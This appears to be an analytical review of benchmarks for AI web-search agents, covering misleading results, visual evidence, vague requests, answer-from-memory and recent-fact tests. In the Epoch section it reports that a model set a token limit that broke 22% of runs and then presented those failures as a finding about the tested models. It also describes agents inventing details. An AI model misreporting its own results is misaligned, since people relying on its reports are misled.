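Vagueness comes from the request. "Find that article about someone who bought a lighthouse" would be vague even if every page on the web were accurate and up to date.

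### Questions that attract misleading results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces 254 questions for which a Google search returns either a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer. One asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on deep neural networks. Most results point to their 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Another asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. No such cube exists. Most results give 1729, which isn't a cube but is the smallest number that can be written this way.

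The researchers call the full set Seal-Hard. Its 111-question subset, Seal-0, contains only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed in 10 to 15 attempts. These models' 0% scores on Seal-0 therefore result from how the researchers chose the questions. The table shows results for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, with search | Seal-0, with search |
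|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| o3 | n/a | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% | 43.2% |

Adding search results halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard. The model and questions stayed the same, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, so the search results apparently led it to abandon correct answers it already had. On questions about 2025, which it could not have learned about in training, accuracy rose from zero to 5.4%.

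However, DeepSeek-R1 was given results from a Google search run by software, rather than choosing its own searches. When GPT-4.1 received results this way, it scored 14.6%, slightly worse than with no search, whereas ChatGPT's built-in search raised its score to 20.5%. Some of the harm may therefore come from the way the software supplied the results. Pham and colleagues describe o3-mini as similarly vulnerable, but their figures for it conflict. One set shows its score rising from 12.6% to 14.2% with search, and another shows it falling from 14.6% to 12.2%, perhaps at a different reasoning setting.

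Models reportedly do worse when every search result is unhelpful than when the results conflict. With search, GPT-5 scored 62.7% on questions with only unhelpful results and 64.6% on questions with conflicting results. Without search, it scored 36.4% and 38.9% on the same questions. Searching therefore helped about equally in both cases, so these results don't show that either kind of noise does more harm.

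More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The table shows how many of the 111 Seal-0 questions each of three OpenAI models answered correctly at each level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 | 19 | 16 |

Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading information, but the differences in score are only a few questions each, too small to show that longer reasoning did harm. Repeated attempts helped more. At medium effort, o4-mini answered 5.4% of the questions correctly in one attempt and 16.2% correctly in at least one of five attempts.

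Errors in the reference answers may also lower scores. One question asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since January 2022. The reference answer is 11, the current total of 34 minus the old total of 23. This is the net change, so it would be too low if Google had also closed any offices. Keeping only the questions that models fail makes such errors more common, because a model also fails when its answer differs from a wrong reference answer.

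People found the questions hard too. Five researchers who had not written the questions each tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. o3 scored 28.0% on the same 50 questions. GPT-5 scored 63.8% on the full set, close to the best person's score, but the team tested it after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online.

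### Evidence in images and video

*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added questions that require visual or audio evidence. In one example, the agent must find the year in which Safari overtook Internet Explorer in global market share, according to StatCounter. The answer is in a chart, but the question doesn't mention one, so the agent has to work out what kind of source it needs.

The team wrote 120 of the 162 questions from scratch and built the other 42 by adding steps to questions from SealQA and another set. To make sure that text alone wasn't enough, a reviewer split each question into parts and tried to answer each part from text pages. The reviewer then searched again with the correct answer in the query, looking for any text page that gave that answer. A question passed only if at least one part could not be answered from the text pages found in either search. The team also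 revised or removed questions that ChatGPT consistently answered correctly while browsing. About three-quarters of the final questions require both combining facts and resolving a conflict between different kinds of source.

The researchers tested ten models in up to three settings. In the first, the model had no search tool. In the second, it used its developer's built-in search, which could not process video or audio. In the third, it used a shared scaffold with separate tools for searching, reading a page with its images, and watching YouTube videos. Gemini 3 Flash read the pages and watched the videos, whichever model was being tested. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

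| Model | No search | Built-in search | Common scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | n/a | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.0% | n/a | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1% | n/a | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.9% | 12.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.0% | 15.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 28.8% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 29.0% | 40.1% |
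| Gemini Deep Research | n/a | 33.3% | n/a |

Some of the low scores in the middle column reflect a missing tool. When the team added a video tool to Gemini 3.1 Pro's built-in search, the model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 37.5%, which closed most of the gap with its score in the common scaffold.

Wang, Wan and colleagues then examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence it retrieved but only 31.4% of the reference evidence. In a sample of 50 two-step questions, 57.7% of the failures began at the first step, so the agent often started the second step with the wrong person, place or video.

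Contradictions alone did not make questions unusually hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 57.1% of the questions that involved only a conflict between sources and 55.2% of those that required only joining facts, but just 34.5% of those that involved both. The first two groups together contain only about 43 questions, so the comparison between them is rough.

Some agents searched for too long. Gemini Deep Research reached its 15-minute limit without an answer on 33.1% of questions. If those counted as wrong, it was right on about half of the questions it finished, so its score depends heavily on the limit. With built-in search, the Gemini Pro models returned nothing in 12.7% of cases because they exceeded a limit on tool calls.

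Extra reasoning helped more here than on SealQA. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's thinking effort from none to the highest level added 8.6 points to its score in the common scaffold, compared with 3.1 points without search. The flat results on SealQA therefore don't establish a general rule about reasoning over noisy evidence.

Five undergraduates tried 50 of the questions using ordinary web search and no AI tools. They answered 71.4% correctly, averaging about three searches and four minutes per question. Ten of their roughly 14 mistakes were miscounts or wrong details taken from the right source.

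Wang, Wan and colleagues say that people chose sources far more precisely than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since 38.1% of the pages people visited were reference sources, compared with 1.8% for the agent. This comparison looks unfair because the agent's figure appears to count all of the roughly 64 addresses it came across per question, although it opened only three or four pages. The agent came across more of the reference sources than people did (61.4% compared with 48.9%) but still answered far fewer questions correctly.

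### How much of the difficulty comes from noise

To measure the effect of noise, the MERRIN team reduced it by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro progressively more help finding the right sources.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 40.1% |
| The right sources mixed into every set of search results | 43.4% |
| Only the right sources, which it could open with its tools | 45.5% |
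| The contents of the right sources, placed directly in its context | 47.7% |

Removing the other search results raised the score by 2.1 points (the difference between the second and third rows), which is within the variation between runs. Even with exactly the evidence it needed, the model failed more than half of the questions. MERRIN therefore mainly tests whether a model can interpret images and videos and combine facts from them, and a low score is weak evidence of how well an agent copes with misleading pages.

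Pham and colleagues ran a similar test and found larger gains. Given only the documents that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on SealQA's questions, compared with 20.5% when it searched. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 15.4% in the same set of results. Finding the right page and ignoring the others accounts for much of the difficulty, but both models still failed about half of the questions when given only the supporting documents.

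These gains come from sparing the model two tasks, finding the right page and ignoring the wrong ones. LongSeal, a further version of the test, isolates the second task. It always places one right document in the model's context among hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but don't support the right answer. In these results, the right document comes first.

| Model | 12 hard negatives | 20 hard negatives | 30 hard negatives |
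|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o-mini almost stopped finding the answer, while the newer GPT-4.1-mini lost only about three points. The average prompt also grew from 27,600 to 70,100 tokens, so some of the drop may come from length rather than misleading content. Sensitivity to irrelevant documents varies between models, so a result for one generation may not hold for the next.

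None of these experiments measures the effect of near-duplicates. Pham and colleagues removed duplicates from their document sets, so LongSeal can't show whether an agent would mistake repeated copies of a claim for independent confirmations.

### Vague requests

*Needle in the Web* tests how agents handle vague requests. Its queries imitate someone who half remembers an article. In one example, a person has read about scientists who recovered proteins from a 24-million-year-old rhino fossil, but remembers only that scientists extracted proteins from some ancient material. Wang, Fan and colleagues gave agents three such impressions at a time and asked for a page that mentions all three.

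A language model judged whether each page fitted the description, and a page other than the original could count as correct. Six systems made nearly 4,000 attempts, and about 1,140 succeeded. Only seven of the successes used a different page, so most queries that agents could solve seem to have had only one answer that they could find.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 27.1% | 12.3% |
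| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 30.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 53.6% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Search-R1 | 50.9% | 30.6% | 9.9% |
| DeepResearcher | 57.7% | 27.5% | 12.7% |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 16.7% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Human experts | 85.7% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The experts attempted 84 queries, divided evenly among the three levels, with 15 minutes per query. Their success rate barely fell on the hard queries, while the agents' fell sharply. This is good evidence of a specific weakness in the agents, because people should also have struggled if the hard queries contained too little information.

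Some of the causes were technical. The three open-source agents often failed to load whole pages, even from large sites such as CNN. Search-R1 passed on only the parts of a page that matched the search result's extract, so it sometimes failed to recognise the right page when it was in the results. CognitiveKernel-Pro often used code to search pages for the query's exact words, which failed because the queries contain no quotations from the original article.

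Agents also misused search engines. After finding pages that each met one condition, an agent trying to narrow them down would search the whole web again with different keywords and get mostly unrelated pages. Or it would put every condition into a single search, which did not help either. The commercial systems typically made only one or two searches per query, so they may have stopped too early on queries that an agent could solve with more searches.

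Although these requests are vague, the person has a particular page in mind, and the agent can check whether a candidate fits. *Needle in the Web* doesn't test whether an agent can help someone work out what would count as a good answer, which a person asking for help choosing a career may not know.

### Stopping early and getting details wrong

*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) tested longer requests. Each of its 302 tasks starts with a broad search, such as listing every film that earned over $1 billion. The agent then has to investigate one result further, for instance by finding the film with the highest return, its most important award, and the city that hosted the award. The tasks have four subtasks on average, each with its own reference answer. Human demonstrations averaged 272.5 browser steps per task.

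Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode completed the most tasks, at 10.3%. OpenAI's o3 in deep research mode got the largest share of the requested items right, at 36.2%. GPT-5 with a search tool completed 9.9% of the tasks, and only 15.6% even when the team supplied the answer to the first subtask.

The team observed that agents often stopped after only a few searches. Agents also tended to type full sentences into the search engine instead of keywords, which produced worse results. The study doesn't measure how much either habit lowered the scores. Stopping early can't fully explain the scores, because among agents that controlled a browser, o3 took relatively few steps and still got the most items right.

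Wrong details were a larger problem for the strongest systems. GPT-5 sorted the failures into four types, and one answer could have several.

| System | False statements | Incomplete answers | Nothing found | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, deep research | 63% | 30% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 44% | 36% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5, search tool | 46% | 42% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5, browser | 17% | 55% | 20% | 8% |

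In one task, an agent wrongly described Andy Warhol's silkscreen *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn* as an oil painting, and so named it as the most expensive oil painting sold in 2022. In another, an agent found the right city and year for a traffic scheme but reported traffic speeds instead of the required percentage reduction.

The VeriGUI Team concludes that agents often reach relevant pages and then invent or approximate details. The examples fit this conclusion, but the table classifies the mistakes in the answers, not their causes. An invented number and one copied from the wrong line of the right page would both count as false statements.

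The scaffold again made a large difference. GPT-5 got 32.5% of the items right with a plain search tool and 14.6% when it controlled a browser, where it more often gave incomplete answers. Task difficulty alone therefore can't explain these low scores.

### Judging a long answer with a program

Some requests have no fixed answer because the right answer changes over time. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), from Ohio State University and Amazon, contains 130 long tasks, many of which depend on current information such as prices. One asks for five pieces of furniture from IKEA that meet a list of requirements and a budget. Two agents could give different correct answers, and both answers could be out of date a month later.

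The researchers therefore wrote a separate judging program for each task. A language model first extracts names, prices and web addresses from the agent's answer. It then checks many small statements, such as whether a wardrobe meets a required condition and whether the cited page supports the stated price. The program arranges these checks in a tree and records a score at each node. The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603.

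Each check at the bottom of the tree scores 0 or 1. Above that level, each node v has some essential criteria K(v) and some other criteria N(v), and its score s(v) is:

- 0, if any criterion in K(v) scores below 1
- the average score of the criteria in N(v), if every criterion in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) isn't empty
- 1, otherwise

In the furniture task, each suitable piece of furniture earns partial credit, but an agent that exceeds the budget scores 0. An agent that stays within budget and finds four suitable pieces out of five scores 0.8.

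To check the programs, the researchers had a person repeat 720 of the smallest judgements. The person disagreed with the programs on 35 of them, and a second review found that the person was wrong in 27. The team counts seven of the other eight as errors by the programs, which gives an accuracy of 99.03%. A developer of the judging programs did the second review and looked only at the disagreements, so any mistakes that the person and the programs shared would have gone unnoticed.

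In the remaining disagreement, an agent cited two sources for a year, one of which gave 2016 and the other 2017. The program accepted 2016 because the researchers require only one supporting source. Like WebGPT's contractors, the program checks whether a source supports a claim without checking whether the source is correct. An agent that finds a false page and reports it accurately can pass, so the test can't show whether agents choose well between conflicting sources.

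| System | Average score | Tasks fully completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 6% | Under 1 minute |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 10% | 9.7 minutes |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 18% | 7.4 minutes |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 27% | 5.7 minutes |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 28% | 8.4 minutes |
| People | 0.79 | 54% | 18.4 minutes |

The best agent achieved about half the human completion rate in less than half the time. The comparison is approximate because people attempted only 30 of the tasks, while the agents attempted 120. Three people tried each of those 30 tasks, and at least one succeeded completely on 83% of them, so most of the tasks were possible and individuals often failed through carelessness. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, a Canadian university, as American.

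Most of the agents did worse on the 57 tasks that explicitly depended on current information. People and OpenAI Operator, which controls a browser, did about as well on these as on the other tasks, or better. Search engines don't index much of what appears after a visitor chooses dates or filters, so an agent that can't operate a website may miss it. Operator often reached the right page but then gave a slightly wrong address for it.

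### Research work with no answer key

Graders can also use checklists for work that requires judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marks its output against the same criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

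The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, without attributing them to the token limit.

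A second round in November covered newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These tasks measure much more than browsing and don't isolate the effect of noisy pages, but the pilot experiment shows that a model can produce results and then misinterpret them. The lack of any passes is also less striking because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably in most attempts.

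### Distinct weakness, or harder questions and older models?

Low scores on these tests partly reflect how researchers chose the tasks. Pham and colleagues kept questions that several models failed, the MERRIN team removed questions that ChatGPT reliably solved, and Epoch dropped a task once a model could do it. Such tests help find failures but can't show how common those failures are in ordinary use.

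Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on BrowseComp and 40.1% on MERRIN, while people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted and 71.4% of the MERRIN questions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's lower score on MERRIN, since people did better on that test. Different people took the two tests, and the removal of questions that ChatGPT could answer made MERRIN harder for models, but the reversal is too large to dismiss. It suggests a weakness with images and video that BrowseComp scores don't show.

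The evidence that agents have a distinct weakness with conflicting text is less convincing. Search results clearly made DeepSeek-R1's answers worse, but GPT-5 gained 26 points from searching on the same question set. In MERRIN, questions with conflicting sources were no harder than questions that required joining facts. Mind2Web 2 doesn't penalise an agent for trusting a false page.

Most of the evidence also comes from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

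| Test | Newest models in these results | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SealQA, Seal-0 | GPT-5 | 43.2% correct |
| MERRIN | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.1% correct |
| *Needle in the Web* | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.2% correct |
| *VeriWeb* | GPT-5 | 10.3% of tasks completed |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Mid-2025 research agents | 28% of tasks completed |
| Epoch's tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | No model met the standard |

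Only Epoch's results cover models from late 2026, so the other figures are a poor guide to what current agents would score. On Seal-0, for example, scores rose from 17.1% for o3 at its best reasoning setting to 43.2% for GPT-5, which the team tested after the questions came out. *Needle in the Web* is probably the most dated, since the commercial systems in its tests made only one or two searches per query and newer agents can make hundreds. Epoch's results show that agents still have difficulty with open-ended work despite progress on benchmarks.

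## When an agent answers from memory instead of searching

A browsing agent can get a question right because it already knew the answer. PaLM did slightly better on HotpotQA from memory than with ReAct's search tool, and newer models can answer many BrowseComp questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp*, a paper by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, tries to measure how much this matters. It concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and then use the web mainly to confirm it, which it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence.

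### BrowseComp with the tools removed

The researchers first ran six models closed-book on BrowseComp and three other question sets, with four attempts per question. Across the 24 combinations of model and question set, pass@4 averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. A model can answer from memory even if the question itself was not in its training data. For example, if that data included enough about video games, the model may identify LocoRoco from the release date and the birthdays.

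Two models with similar BrowseComp totals got there in different ways.

| Model | Pass@4 without tools | Gain from tools | Pass@4 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |

If each model can still answer the same questions with tools that it answered correctly without them, memory could account for about 61% of MiniMax's correct answers and 29% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek would probably be the better choice for questions that neither model can answer from memory, although its total score is lower.

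However, the researchers turned DeepSeek's thinking mode off in the closed-book test but left MiniMax's uncontrolled, so DeepSeek might have answered more questions from memory with thinking on. Thinking alone doesn't explain MiniMax's high score, because the GLM and Kimi models reasoned at length but scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. The test also can't rule out that MiniMax was trained on leaked answers.

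Pass@4 also credits lucky guesses, and models were prompted to commit to their "best educated guess". MiniMax's average accuracy over the four attempts could be as low as 11.1%, which would suggest guesswork rather than stable knowledge.

Aji and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses in their own closed-book screening. They excluded a question if one model answered it correctly and the answer was hard to guess, such as a precise number, but required two correct models if the answer was easier to guess, such as a city in Indonesia. The final set therefore includes 44 questions that one model had answered correctly without searching.

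### Searching when the evidence is gone

The researchers then gave the models a search tool that could not find the answer. They took the fixed corpus from Chen, Ma and colleagues' *BrowseComp-Plus* and removed every document labelled as supporting a correct answer, leaving only irrelevant documents and hard negatives.

| Model | Pass@4 without tools | Pass@4 with search but no supporting documents |
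|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

(The study gives DeepSeek's closed-book score as 20.4% in one place and 22.5% in another, without explaining the difference.)

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The researchers argue that a robust agent would discount useless results and keep a plausible answer, so the drop shows that searching led agents to abandon correct answers. Search results also halved DeepSeek-R1's score on SealQA.

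But an agent that drops an unsupported answer may be behaving well. Suppose that it is 25% sure of a guess, and that its searches would find support 80% of the time if the guess were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. If it finds no support, its confidence should fall to

P(right | no support) = (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

The agent can't detect that someone deleted the evidence. At 7%, the honest reply is "I don't know", which scores the same as a wrong answer. Adopting a wrong answer from a hard negative would be a real mistake, but the study doesn't report how often agents did that and how often they said they didn't know.

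The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt required a best guess, while the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". This difference may explain some of the drop. A fairer test would use the same instructions in both conditions and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The 6.2% average also shows that these agents seldom submitted a correct remembered answer when they could find no evidence for it. So many correct answers on the ordinary BrowseComp test probably came from memory and evidence together.

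### Where the queries come from

To see how agents combine memory and search, the researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In the lighthouse example, Ada Renwick's name first appears on a web page, so the query about her birthplace came from retrieval. If the agent had searched for "Calderhaven architects" before any page mentioned Calderhaven, that query would have come from the model.

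For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model itself, and the share passed 60% late in the search. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the previous query. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a similar habit of opening pages from a search even though the summaries already show that the query was unproductive. The paper attributes this to the agent judging the results with its own earlier actions in view.

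Some queries that originate from the model are ways of looking for the answer rather than guesses at it. An agent trying to identify the game LocoRoco, for example, might search for interviews in which designers discuss their first sketches, without yet having a particular game in mind. The published figures don't separate these queries from guesses, so they don't show that agents spend more than half of their queries checking answers they already have in mind.

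The researchers also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These rates may be somewhat too low, because they exclude evidence that an agent returned to later, and an agent may not need to mention a page that only repeats a known fact.

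Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026), strong models including GPT-5 often failed on questions even when the answer was in the text they had retrieved. That study treats accuracy as the chance of retrieving the evidence multiplied by the chance of using it. This leaves out answers from memory. If R means that the agent retrieved the evidence, the full expression is

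P(correct) = P(R) × P(correct | R) + P(not R) × P(correct | not R)

The last product covers memory and guesswork. Deleting the supporting documents sets P(R) to zero and leaves only that product.

### A test built on recent facts

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They excluded widely reported events, which models might soon learn about through later training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's total earnings.

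Annotators turned these events into questions with several clues and a short answer. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found a replacement for every recent page. They also discarded any question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes.

A question that starts from a recent event can still have an old answer. One question starts with a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and ends by asking when a similar flaw occurred in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, which a model could guess. Such guesses can't have added much to the scores, though, because every model scored below 2% without search.

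With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. These scores are averages over four attempts (avg@4), so luck inflates them less than it does the closed-book BrowseComp figures.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
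| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are one point apart on BrowseComp and ten points apart on LiveBrowseComp, with DeepSeek ahead. The wider gap is consistent with their closed-book scores, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. MiniMax answered almost twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM 5.1 did, yet its score fell slightly less from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp. Answering from memory can therefore explain only part of a model's drop.

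### Were the new questions simply harder?

People's results suggest that LiveBrowseComp's questions are not inherently harder than BrowseComp's. Annotators who had not written any of the questions tried both sets. They solved 31% of LiveBrowseComp and 30% of BrowseComp, and took similar amounts of time. If the LiveBrowseComp questions needed longer chains of searches or had vaguer clues, people should have struggled more with them too. The study doesn't give the number of people or questions, so the margin of error is unknown.

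The human comparison only partly answers the objection that search engines may index recent pages poorly. People also used web search, so they would have had trouble finding a page that no search engine had indexed. But they could use an ordinary browser, while the agents had one search service and a tool that fetched a page's text. In the *Mind2Web 2* tests, most agents did worse on tasks that depended on current information, but people and an agent that controlled a browser did not. Some of the drop on LiveBrowseComp may therefore come from the agents' tools.

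The comparison says nothing about whether the closed-book scores include lucky guesses, or whether agents were right to drop unsupported answers.

Agents do worse without help from memory, but they can still find obscure new facts about as often as people who search for two hours or more. Eight of the 11 models scored above the 31% that people managed, and almost none of their correct answers can have come from memory alone. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* overstated the result in reporting that search performance "falls apart" when models have to go beyond what they know.

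*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a separate test of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, generated by software, whose answers depend on information from 2026. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. People had up to two hours per question and solved 22% of those they tried. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess, because they judged only the final answers.

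Their results also show that a limit on tool calls can make an agent look bad at searching. Each agent could make up to 40 calls. At its highest reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower effort, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% of them and scored 34.5%.

### One model behind the change in rankings

The LiveBrowseComp researchers also argue that a model's rank on an older test is a poor guide to its rank on a live one. They measured this with the rank correlation

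ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If both tests rank the models in the same order, ρ is 1. They report a ρ of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, neither of which uses fresh facts.

With only 11 models, this difference depends on one of them. DeepSeek v3.2 ranks last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp, so its squared rank difference is 25, half the total of 50 for all the models. The published scores give a ρ of 0.77, slightly higher than the reported 0.74. Without DeepSeek v3.2, BrowseComp predicts the LiveBrowseComp ranking (ρ = 0.92) at least as well as it predicts the Chinese BrowseComp-ZH ranking (ρ = 0.86).

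Two comparisons cast doubt on DeepSeek v3.2's unusually small drop. Its scores on the two older tests, 51.4% and 65.0%, are identical to the published scores that Wang and colleagues quote, so they may come from a different scaffold. On EvoBrowseComp's English questions, it scored 28.4 points lower than on BrowseComp, a larger drop than GLM-5's 22.8 points or Qwen3.5-397B's 27.0.

Many of the gaps between models are also small. With 335 questions, a score of about 40% has a margin of error of up to five points, so the test can't reliably separate the top four models.

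None of the 11 models could summarise or clear its context during a search, and better scaffolds have since produced higher scores. XYZAILab's model card for *XYZ-Aquila-pro*, which used a scaffold with context management, reports 53.7% on LiveBrowseComp and 84.8% on BrowseComp. The developer's smaller model scored 48.7% and 78.8%. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists 51.39 for what appears to be the smaller model in another scaffold. Both models still scored 30 or 31 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, so context management raises scores without eliminating the difference between the two tests.

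LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated. Its facts were at most 90 days old when the researchers wrote the questions, but a model trained later may have learned them. A high score from a newer model is therefore hard to interpret without a new closed-book test. Wang and colleagues plan to replace questions every year, removing those that most leading models can answer without tools.

### Why guessing first can be good searching

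People who search well also use what they know. A doctor who suspects a rare disease looks it up by name, which is quicker than reading about every disease with the same symptoms. Checking a candidate answer is often much easier than finding one. *AREX* (2026) calls this difference the "discovery-verification asymmetry".

Suppose that checking a guess takes c lookups and a search without one takes D. If the guess is right with probability p, checking it first takes c + (1 − p)D lookups on average, which is less than D whenever

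p > c / D

For LocoRoco, c is about 4 and D could be as high as 600, so a guess is worth checking even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. An agent that identifies the game by checking a guess has confirmed its answer with evidence, but its score still overstates how well it would do on a subject it knew nothing about.

The calculation assumes that the agent gives up a wrong guess once the evidence fails to support it. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents do this on BrowseComp. They measured how often an agent used its queries to investigate a specific candidate answer and how often it changed direction. Agents succeeded most often when they did both frequently. They succeeded only 25% of the time when they pursued specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction frequently without pursuing specific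 candidates.

Zhou and colleagues also found that about 78% of failed BrowseComp attempts went wrong during early exploration, before the agent had a reliable direction. Their remedy, HypoSearch, has the model propose up to five hypotheses, investigates each in a separate branch, and compares the evidence. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of that gain seems to come from making several attempts, since running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%. The clearer benefit is the reduction in tool calls, which with Kimi-K2.5 was about 35% compared with five full searches.

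Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an agent's initial hypothesis is wrong. They generated small fictional worlds, so that models could not already know the answers, and compared the same agent with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how many percentage points the suggestion lowered each model's accuracy and the share of runs in which a search returned evidence against the suggestion.

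| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in runs that found opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models found opposing evidence much less often after a wrong suggestion, so better queries might have helped them. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found it just as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 was slightly more accurate with the wrong suggestion, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A wrong starting hypothesis is therefore not always harmful.

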